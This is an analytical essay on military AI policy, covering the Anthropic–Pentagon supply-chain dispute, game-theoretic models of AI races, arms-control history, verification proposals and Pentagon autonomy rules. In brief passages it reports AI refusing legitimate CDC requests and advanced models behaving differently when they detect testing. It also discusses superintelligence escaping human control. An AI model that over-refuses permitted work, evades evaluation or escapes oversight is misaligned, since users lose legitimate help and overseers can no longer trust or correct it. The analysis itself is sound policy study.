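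The main difference is in the row on weapons. Anthropic's limit would have applied even if the Pentagon considered an autonomous weapon lawful. OpenAI's limit depends on rules the government writes, but OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limit. In an internal memo that the press later obtained, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

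Yet OpenAI kept more power than Anthropic had in one respect. OpenAI says that it runs its own safety software around the model, whereas the district court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement, though it may conflict with NSPM-11's later rule against suppliers that can interfere with a system in use.

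Other suppliers followed. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the department reached agreements in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the order, in which the court wrote that Anthropic's refusal prompted Hegseth's decision.

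On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, of the district court in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. By then the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that officials didn't trust Anthropic, but Lin thought the officials' conduct contradicted this. Officials had threatened to compel the company to keep supplying them, and by spring several agencies were working with it on Mythos, a newer model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

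On September 25, the appeals court ruled the other way, by two votes to one, in the case under the second law, a 2018 act on supply-chain security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority relied partly on restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The judges also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. They held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's opinions.

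Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the act's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Henderson had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable".

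On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

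### What the Pentagon was asking for

The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon wants control over how it uses AI, but weak evidence that it wants outcome-optimized AI. Hegseth admired the model he had and threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying it. A buyer who wanted a differently trained model would have had little reason to do that. The two limits were also contract terms, so removing them would not have changed Claude's own behaviour.

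The Pentagon has reasons to want control over its AI even if it doesn't want the AI to be ruthless. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department could phone the company for permission when it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack can't wait for a supplier's permission. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a supplier can't expect to be part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". On this view, elected officials should decide how the country fights, and even a wise company has no authority to overrule them.

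Anthropic's argument about weapons was also partly about obedience. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude might not do what its users intended if it fought without supervision, and Anthropic feared that the model would make lethal mistakes during a lawful mission. The Pentagon feared a different kind of disobedience, in which the supplier, or limits the supplier had trained into the model, would stop such a mission.

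The appeals court's reasoning about usage restrictions does extend to restraint in the model's own conduct. If the government treats every refusal as a defect, suppliers will train their models to refuse less. The district court's order describes one such case from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. These refusals were probably mistakes, since disease experts have good reasons to ask about dangerous germs. But an adjustment that helps epidemiologists could also remove a refusal that ought to stay, which would make the model less restrained without making it any more results-driven.

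Other suppliers can also see what refusing cost Anthropic. The company says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business, Reuters reported, and the label came shortly before a planned share sale. A firm that expects the same treatment has a reason to give up its limits before anyone asks. Because firms act on what they expect, this kind of selection can change a whole industry after a single example. So far, it has favoured suppliers that leave decisions to the government, however they train their models.

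### How obedience removes restraint

An obedient system does what it is told, so its restraint depends entirely on its commander. If an officer forbids fire on anyone who is surrendering, an obedient machine will comply even when frightened or angry soldiers wouldn't. Under such orders, it can follow the law of war better than human troops do.

Human armies contain many people who can refuse. Suppose that a criminal operation needs the cooperation of n people, and that each independently has a probability r of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is

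(1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 10% and the operation needs 20 people, that chance is about 12%. With five people it rises to 59%, and if one officer can do everything with obedient machines, it is 90%. The chance rises because the operation needs fewer people, not because anyone has become crueller or begun to care more about results.

The formula overstates the protection whenever a commander can replace those who refuse, or when people follow one another's example. In Józefów, some of the policemen declined to take part and the rest carried out the massacre. Refusal is much more effective when the people refusing are hard to replace. In August 1991, officers of the Soviet special forces unit Alpha declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards. The plotters would have had another option if they had commanded a force of obedient robots.

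American soldiers have a legal duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. "Any lawful use" does not set the same limit for a machine, because in practice the contract lets the government decide what is lawful. A model that judged orders for itself would sometimes be wrong and would be hard for an army to plan around, but one that never did so would carry out even an order that any decent soldier would refuse. Cowen's conclusion that the danger lies in the people giving orders is correct but incomplete, because obedient machines increase that danger by replacing people who could have refused.

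### How time pressure turns obedience into delegation

Obedience also requires someone with time to give orders. If a team of 20 using Maven met the army's goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, compared with two hours in an older team of 2,000. That is enough time to approve a recommendation but not to investigate it much.

A commander who values civilian lives may still drop human checks on targets if the enemy moves fast enough. For example, a system might recommend 100 targets, 10 of them mistakes. A human check might catch eight of the mistakes, but some genuine targets would escape in the meantime.

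| Situation | Genuine targets hit | Mistaken strikes | Hits lost per mistake prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 90 | 10 | – |
| Check, and 5% of genuine targets escape | 85.5 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Check, and 20% of genuine targets escape | 72 | 2 | 2.25 |

A commander who considers a mistaken strike as bad as losing one hit should keep the check in the slower fight and drop it in the faster one. The commander's values and the machine's error rate are the same in both, but under time pressure the check loses four times as many hits. The Pentagon's January strategy adds to this pressure by directing officials to measure "operational cycle-time", which improves when a unit skips a check, whether or not the enemy is moving quickly.

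Delegation also shifts orders from specifying actions to specifying results. An order to fire at a particular launcher leaves the machine little to decide, while an order to keep missiles away from a city requires it to choose the means. Many Western armies already command people this way, under a doctrine called mission command. Officers tell their subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to work out how. This works because officers and subordinates share many unstated assumptions, such as that an order to clear a road doesn't include shelling the refugees on it.

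How a system is trained affects whether it respects these unspoken limits. An imitation-grounded system may have learned many of them, since people rarely write about a lieutenant who shells refugees except to condemn him. A system trained only on a score for keeping roads open has not learned them. A buyer who wants obedience in this fuller sense therefore has a reason to want AI that stays close to human conduct, which counts against the fifth premise.

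Unspoken limits are also hard to test. A trial can easily show how many missiles got through and how quickly the system reacted, but a breach of common sense may turn up only once in thousands of engagements. Two systems that accepted the same order could both count as obedient, so an army that asked for obedience would end up choosing between them on results, by the number of missiles each stopped.

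### What China's military wants

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) probably has the strongest institutional reason of any great power's military to want obedience. It belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state, and party leaders insist on "absolute" loyalty. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing to enforce martial law. The party imprisoned him, and his troops went in under other officers. That episode gives party leaders an obvious reason to want machines that don't refuse orders and to fear machines that choose their own means.

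The PLA also wants results, but doubts that its people can achieve them. Chinese military newspapers have complained for a decade about the "five incapables", a label for officers who can't assess a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. AI could make up for some of these failings. China's 2019 defence white paper said that war was moving towards "intelligent" warfare, and PLA writers have since developed the idea at length.

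In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, described wishes for both results and obedience. Some Chinese strategists expected combat to become too fast for human minds, which would push people out of many decisions. But she noted that the People's Liberation Army tends to concentrate authority at high levels and is reluctant to let junior officers decide. AI might therefore help senior commanders manage more of a battle themselves.

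Two reported experiments point to different kinds of AI. In 2021 the PLA's newspaper described simulated dogfights in which an AI shot down Fang Guoyu, a prize-winning fighter pilot. Fang said that it was easy to beat at first, but that it learned from each fight and eventually used his own tactics against him. The air force valued the system as a training partner because it won. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported on an "AI commander" at a PLA college that stood in for a senior general in large computer war games. Its designers modelled it on human commanders, including their personalities and flaws. They kept it in the laboratory because party rules reserve real command for people.

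In the second experiment, the military chose imitation because the college needed a stand-in that behaved like a general, and copying a general was the obvious way to get one. But a simulation in which that stand-in fights millions of battles would also be a good place to train a system that beats it.

Some Chinese experts share American worries about reliability. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI. Many of the writers doubted that the PLA had good enough data, or that commanders could trust systems whose reasoning they couldn't follow. The Chinese government said in a 2021 paper on military AI that weapons should stay under human control. It may have said so for diplomatic reasons, whatever it intends, but the journal articles are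 harder to dismiss that way because Chinese specialists wrote most of them for one another.

NSPM-11 gives no evidence for its complaint that America's competitors neglect human oversight. Published Chinese writing suggests a position closer to the American one, with a leadership that wants fast, effective systems and also wants to keep command of them. This evidence is limited because it comes from journal articles and newspaper stories rather than contracts, and the PLA doesn't publish the tests a weapon must pass before it is accepted.

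In both countries, then, the fifth premise is doubtful for systems that advise commanders or draft plans, because buyers have time to insist on control and few results to measure. It is much stronger for missile defence, drone swarms and cyber defence, where orders have to be given as goals, a person can't approve each step, and every engagement produces a result that can be scored.

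## When rival states can agree to limit such systems

Armies have good reasons to buy results-driven AI for missile defence, drone swarms and cyber defence, but two rivals might both be safer if neither used it, in which case they could agree to limit its use. The sixth premise is that neither agreement between states nor military doctrine will stop the shift towards such systems. Whether agreement could stop it depends mainly on how dangerous a system is to the state that deploys it, and on whether each state can tell what the other is doing.

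### A game between two states

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to deploy a results-driven military system. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one deploys, it gets 4 and the other gets −1. If both deploy, neither gains an advantage and both bear the expense and tension of a race, so each gets 1. Then subtract a cost, c, from any state that deploys, for the danger its own system poses to it. The system might shoot down friendly aircraft, for example, or keep attacking after its commanders tell it to stop. Each state then faces these payoffs:

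| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −1 |
| Deploy | 4 − c | 1 − c |

If the rival holds back, deploying is better only if 4 − c is more than 3, so c must be below 1. If the rival deploys, deploying is better only if 1 − c is more than −1, so c must be below 2.

When c is below 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival does, each state does better by deploying, so both deploy and get less than the 3 each would get if both held back. A promise alone can't solve this, because each state gains by breaking it. When c is between 1 and 2, each state prefers to do whatever its rival does, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a coordination game. When c is above 2, each state is better off holding back even if its rival deploys, so neither needs an agreement.

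When c is between 1 and 2, the choice depends on trust. A state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is also holding back is greater than 2 − c. At c = 1.2, it must be more than 80% sure that its rival is holding back, while at c = 1.8 it need only be more than 20% sure.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, states can restrain themselves if they play repeatedly. Suppose they play every year with c at 0, and each holds back until it catches the other deploying, then deploys permanently. A state that cheats gains 1 a year until its rival finds out and loses 2 a year afterwards. If it values each year 10% less than the year before, it benefits from cheating only if it can hide the system for more than about ten years.

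### Why models of an AI race disagree

Most published models of this kind are about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most work that people do, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Their conclusions differ on whether self-interested states would ever hold back, largely because their assumptions differ about who suffers when a reckless system goes wrong.

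Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. Either country can improve its chances by accelerating and neglecting precautions, but both countries then pay a cost c, whichever of them wins. If x is the chance that a cautious country still beats an accelerating one, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

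(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

For example, if winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and a cautious country has a 25% chance of winning against an accelerating one, the cutoff is 2. When c is above the cutoff, mutual caution is stable, but so is a mutual race. However large c is, a country in this model wants to accelerate if its rival does, because the rival has already exposed both of them to the danger and holding back wouldn't remove it.

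The same change has the same effect in the simple game. If both states lose c whenever either one deploys, a state facing a rival that deploys gets −1 − c by holding back and 1 − c by deploying, so deploying is better by 2 at any c. Holding back is then the better choice only if a state thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is more than 2/(1 + c), which is 50% at c = 3 and 20% at c = 9. Greater danger lowers the trust that states need, but never to zero.

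*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result for the risk that a superintelligence escapes human control and ruins everyone. If W is the value of winning and D is how bad ruin would be, mutual restraint becomes stable once the probability of ruin exceeds W/(W + D). The threshold is 50% if ruin is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because neither state loses if both hold back.

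Fear of losing does raise the amount of trust a state needs, though. In the original game at c = 1.5, a state should hold back if it is more than 50% sure its rival will too. If the loss from being left behind is 5 instead of 1, it has to be more than 90% sure.

The most hopeful result comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They also assume that a disaster would hurt everyone, but in their model the risk depends on how careful the winner was. A state that pauses to work on safety while its rival races might still win, and if it does, there is no disaster. If a racing state wins, the chance of disaster is 15%, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They measure the cost of losing control, C, against the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

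| Assumptions | States race if C is below | States pause whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, little technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30% of the prize, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, states face the same problem of trust as in the simple game. A lead can also prevent agreement. Suppose C = 2 in the first row and one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. The leader should then pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard should race because it otherwise has little chance of winning.

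The models differ in whether a state's own restraint protects it when its rival shows none. For military systems, this depends on the danger. An army that doesn't buy an unreliable air-defence system won't shoot down its own aircraft with it, whatever its enemy buys. But an army that removes its own risky software could still be drawn into an accidental nuclear war by its enemy's, although such a war is probably less likely with one risky system than with two.

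Researchers also disagree about whether repetition helps states cooperate. Abraham and colleagues find that it can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and each side can detect cheating. In Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the two countries start out sabotaging each other, and repetition, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry worse. Only adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

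### What governments think the danger is

States act according to how dangerous they believe AI is. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of it, and they cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence of what defence ministries believe. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was more dangerous than imperfect alignment, which amounts to treating c as small.

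In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think that supporters of a race to superintelligence contradict themselves. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. But if both are true, a race makes war between the great powers more likely and raises the risk of losing control of the technology. Katzke and Futerman therefore see a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

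A government might accept that argument and race anyway. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials may tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War thought communist rule worse than the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could start one.

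A state that deploys alone may also gain less than governments expect. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lone deployer's advantage faded that quickly, its payoff in the simple game might be 3.2 instead of 4, and mutual restraint would be stable at any c above 0.2. However, Abiri's figures compare AI models in general, and a lead in secret military software could last longer.

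For most tactical weapons, c is probably low. An army loses little when a drone misses or crashes, and one that occasionally shoots down its own aircraft may still think its missiles worth having. States have a much stronger self-interested reason to limit systems that could start a nuclear war. They are therefore least likely to agree on limits for drones and missile defence, where armies have the most reason to buy systems that maximize a score.

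### Weapons that states gave up

Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, and neither used it on the battlefield against the other. Germany also had nerve agents, which the Allies lacked. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using gas but not possessing it, and it provided for no inspections. Many members also reserved the right to retaliate. Germany's government murdered millions of people, many of them with gas, so mercy can't explain its restraint on the battlefield.

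Fear of retaliation partly explains the restraint. President Roosevelt promised in 1943 to answer gas with gas, and German officials wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too. Countries that faced no such threat were less restrained. Italy gassed Ethiopian troops and civilians in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. The Geneva Protocol also needed no inspectors to detect large-scale use, because the soldiers attacked would notice it.

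The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that the threat of retaliation doesn't fully explain why the limit on gas lasted. Britain and Germany also began the war with limits on bombing cities and on sinking merchant ships without warning, and those soon collapsed even though both sides could retaliate. Legro attributes the difference to each service's beliefs about how to fight. The German navy saw submarines as weapons against trade, and the Royal Air Force had built itself around bombing, so both pushed to escalate. Neither country's army had made gas central to its plans.

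Richard Price gives more credit to the ban itself in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Governments outlawed gas shells in 1899, before any army had used them. The ban failed in the First World War, but it helped to set gas apart from other weapons, so using it remained a special decision for national leaders and never became as routine as firing artillery. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using gas and told them to leave morality out of it. They advised against it, largely on military grounds.

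Both explanations suggest that states can more easily agree to limit AI before their armies depend on it. That period may be short. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. If Legro is right, officers whose careers depend on such weapons will resist giving them up. Price's argument also requires results-driven AI to be kept in a separate category, which would be hard because it runs on the same computers as any other software.

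Biological weapons are a more discouraging precedent. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme without waiting for the Soviet Union. His advisers thought that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so restraint seemed better whatever the Soviets did. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned possession as well as use but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and within two years founded Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that hid much of a vast weapons programme.

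In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted the breach in 1992. The Soviets had hidden most of the programme for about fifteen years, longer than the ten years that made cheating worthwhile in the repeated game. Some Soviets apparently assumed the Americans were cheating too. Countries later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, saying it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

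Battleships were far easier to limit because each took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch, so nobody could build a secret fleet. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to keep their battleship fleets in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. They scrapped dozens of ships they had built or begun. The limits lasted over a decade, although navies responded by building more large cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't restrict. Japan then stopped accepting a smaller fleet and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

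### What an inspector could see

Foreign observers could count battleships, but they can't see what an AI system has learned to maximize. The penalty for departing from human conduct, β in the earlier formula, is a single number in a configuration file. Training with a lower β can make a system far more ruthless without changing how the aircraft or launcher that carries it looks. Human control is just as hard to see. Many air-defence systems can either wait for an operator to approve each shot or fire by themselves, and the crew can switch modes in moments.

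States have already tried an agreement about settings of this kind. In January 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other. The agreement may have improved relations, but military planners could not rely on it, because either side could have restored the old targets within minutes and neither could check what the other had programmed.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that arms control is hardest when a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones and the technology is used across much of a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors then have to look in many places, and they see many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. AI has both properties, but inspectors could still check some things.

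Computing power is the closest equivalent to battleships. The largest AI models need many thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers. The data centres that house them are visible to satellites and use enormous amounts of electricity. But counting chips shows only how much training a state could do, not what the training rewards. It would also miss small systems, such as the one a small company trained to win DARPA's simulated dogfights. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so a limit on chips might stop working.

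Inspectors could learn more from training logs. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and rerun short stretches of the training to check that the developer had described it truthfully. If a state used 2% of its declared chips for forbidden training, a random sample of 150 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling declared chips would not detect training in a data centre that the state hadn't declared.

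In principle, such logs could even show what score a system had learned to maximize. But armies would be very reluctant to share them, because an enemy who knows how a targeting system scores its options can work out how to fool it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes ways round this. Security features inside the chips, or separate devices attached to them, would confirm that a developer was obeying the rules without revealing everything else. Whistleblower programmes would provide an independent check. Much of the technology doesn't exist yet, and the proposals cover work on thousands of advanced chips, not the processor in a drone.

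Inspectors could also test a finished system. If it never exceeds its orders in n independent tests that resemble real use, they can be 95% confident that it does so less than about 3/n of the time. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 tests without a violation. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently. A state could also load a different version after the inspectors left.

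Records of actual use would avoid some of these problems. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record every engagement, including the human decision to attack, and give an international body a cryptographic fingerprint of each record. After a suspicious incident, the army would have to produce a record that matched the fingerprint, so it couldn't rewrite the record. The record could show that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer had thought about the decision.

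Inspection could therefore work best for the largest civilian and military models and worst for tactical weapons. In the simple game, whether it helps also depends on c. At c = 1.5, evidence that raised a state's confidence in its rival's restraint from 40% to 70% would make it hold back too. Below c = 1, even certainty of the rival's restraint wouldn't help unless breaches were punished.

### Geneva, November 2026

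The main forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them. Members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

Its members held a week-long review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen countries would have accepted a one-year deadline. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other countries continued informally to get around its veto, according to Stanciuc.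 The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

Delegates spent much of the rest of the week on the wording. On Friday afternoon the draft provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol". Overnight, supporters of a treaty accepted weaker and weaker versions, hoping to satisfy Russia and the United States. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and the promise that the instrument would be binding was gone. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

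Under the final decision, countries will develop an instrument by consensus, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not authorize treaty negotiations, and Russia or the United States can veto a binding text later.

Løvold blames both countries for the result, though it was Russia that held out over the final wording. Stanciuc cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria wanted firm rules but softened their positions in the last hours because they feared getting nothing.

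Several powerful states may think autonomous weapons are worth having whatever their rivals do, which would explain the outcome. Distrust could also explain it, since a state that can't check on its rivals has little reason to bind itself. Either way, a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't directly limit results-driven AI. It would restrict what a weapon does without a person's approval, so an army could still use a system trained purely to score hits to recommend targets to an officer.

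Countries that want a treaty could now negotiate one elsewhere, without the states that object. Governments did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel landmines. Most of the world joined, but the United States, Russia and China didn't. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted the ban even though Russia hadn't, but in 2025 they announced that they would leave the treaty because they had come to fear a Russian attack.

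### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The nuclear powers have come closer to agreement. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan have made or supported similar commitments. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026, promising to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases.

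These promises aren't backed by inspections, but they may not need to be. A machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake is so dangerous to its owner that most governments would keep a person in charge even if their rivals didn't. This corresponds to a c above 2 in the simple game, where an agreement changes little. A weaker state might choose differently. Rendall and colleagues think automating launch decisions could appeal to states that are falling behind their rivals, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

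The commitments also allow a great deal of AI. The Pentagon has defined a human "in the loop" as someone who must select and authorize specific targets, and a human "on the loop" as someone who can only step in to stop an attack. Governments have not agreed on shared definitions, and *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, concludes that this is holding back governance. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to enforce the principle. A president could personally make the final decision but base it on software that wrongly reported an attack. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the Arms Control Association calls human control of launches necessary but "woefully insufficient".

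At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that the United States and China would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round of talks in November, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), citing Reuters.

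The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it covers an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target, as one Israeli officer said he did with Lavender.

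American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on the day Bessent spoke. The day before, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules on AI. SIPRI (2026) notes that China has not endorsed the declarations from a series of international summits on responsible military AI. Both governments seem willing to state a principle, but neither has accepted a rule that the other could check.

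The incident channel may be more useful than the principle, because it can work without agreed definitions. If an American drone malfunctioned near a Chinese ship, for example, officials could say so before China retaliated. But a channel that makes accidents less harmful also lowers c. If c fell from 1.2 to 0.8, mutual restraint would no longer be stable, and both states would have a reason to deploy systems they previously considered too dangerous.

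## What a state can require of its own forces and suppliers

A government can set rules for the weapons it buys without a rival's consent. According to the sixth premise, neither these rules nor talks between states will stop the shift towards results-driven systems. The United States is a good test case because it publishes many of its rules and Congress spent much of 2026 arguing about them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

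The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It classifies weapons by who selects the target.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks a target or a specific group, such as one formation of tanks | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can step in and stop it | Not if it defends bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by firing at objects rather than people |
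| Other autonomous | The weapon | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal means such as jamming against objects |

These categories can be hard to tell apart in combat. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

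Every weapon the directive covers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define this phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional researcher's interpretation that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Other requirements are more concrete. For example, a weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request operator input.

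Weapons that need senior approval must get it both before formal development and before they reach the troops. In the first round, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the design. In the second, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The weapon needs new approval if later changes to its algorithms or mission take it substantially outside what they approved. Retraining a drone to pursue hits more ruthlessly could therefore trigger a review, but only if someone notices the change and considers it substantial.

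The deputy defence secretary can waive these approvals if there is an urgent military need. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified explanation of each waiver within 30 days. DefenseScoop (2024) found that officials would tell the public little about which weapons had been reviewed or what the reviewers had decided.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and any system that isn't a weapon. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said in 2023 that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon or cover early scientific research. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets has become a weapon system in its own right, and the rules should treat it as one.

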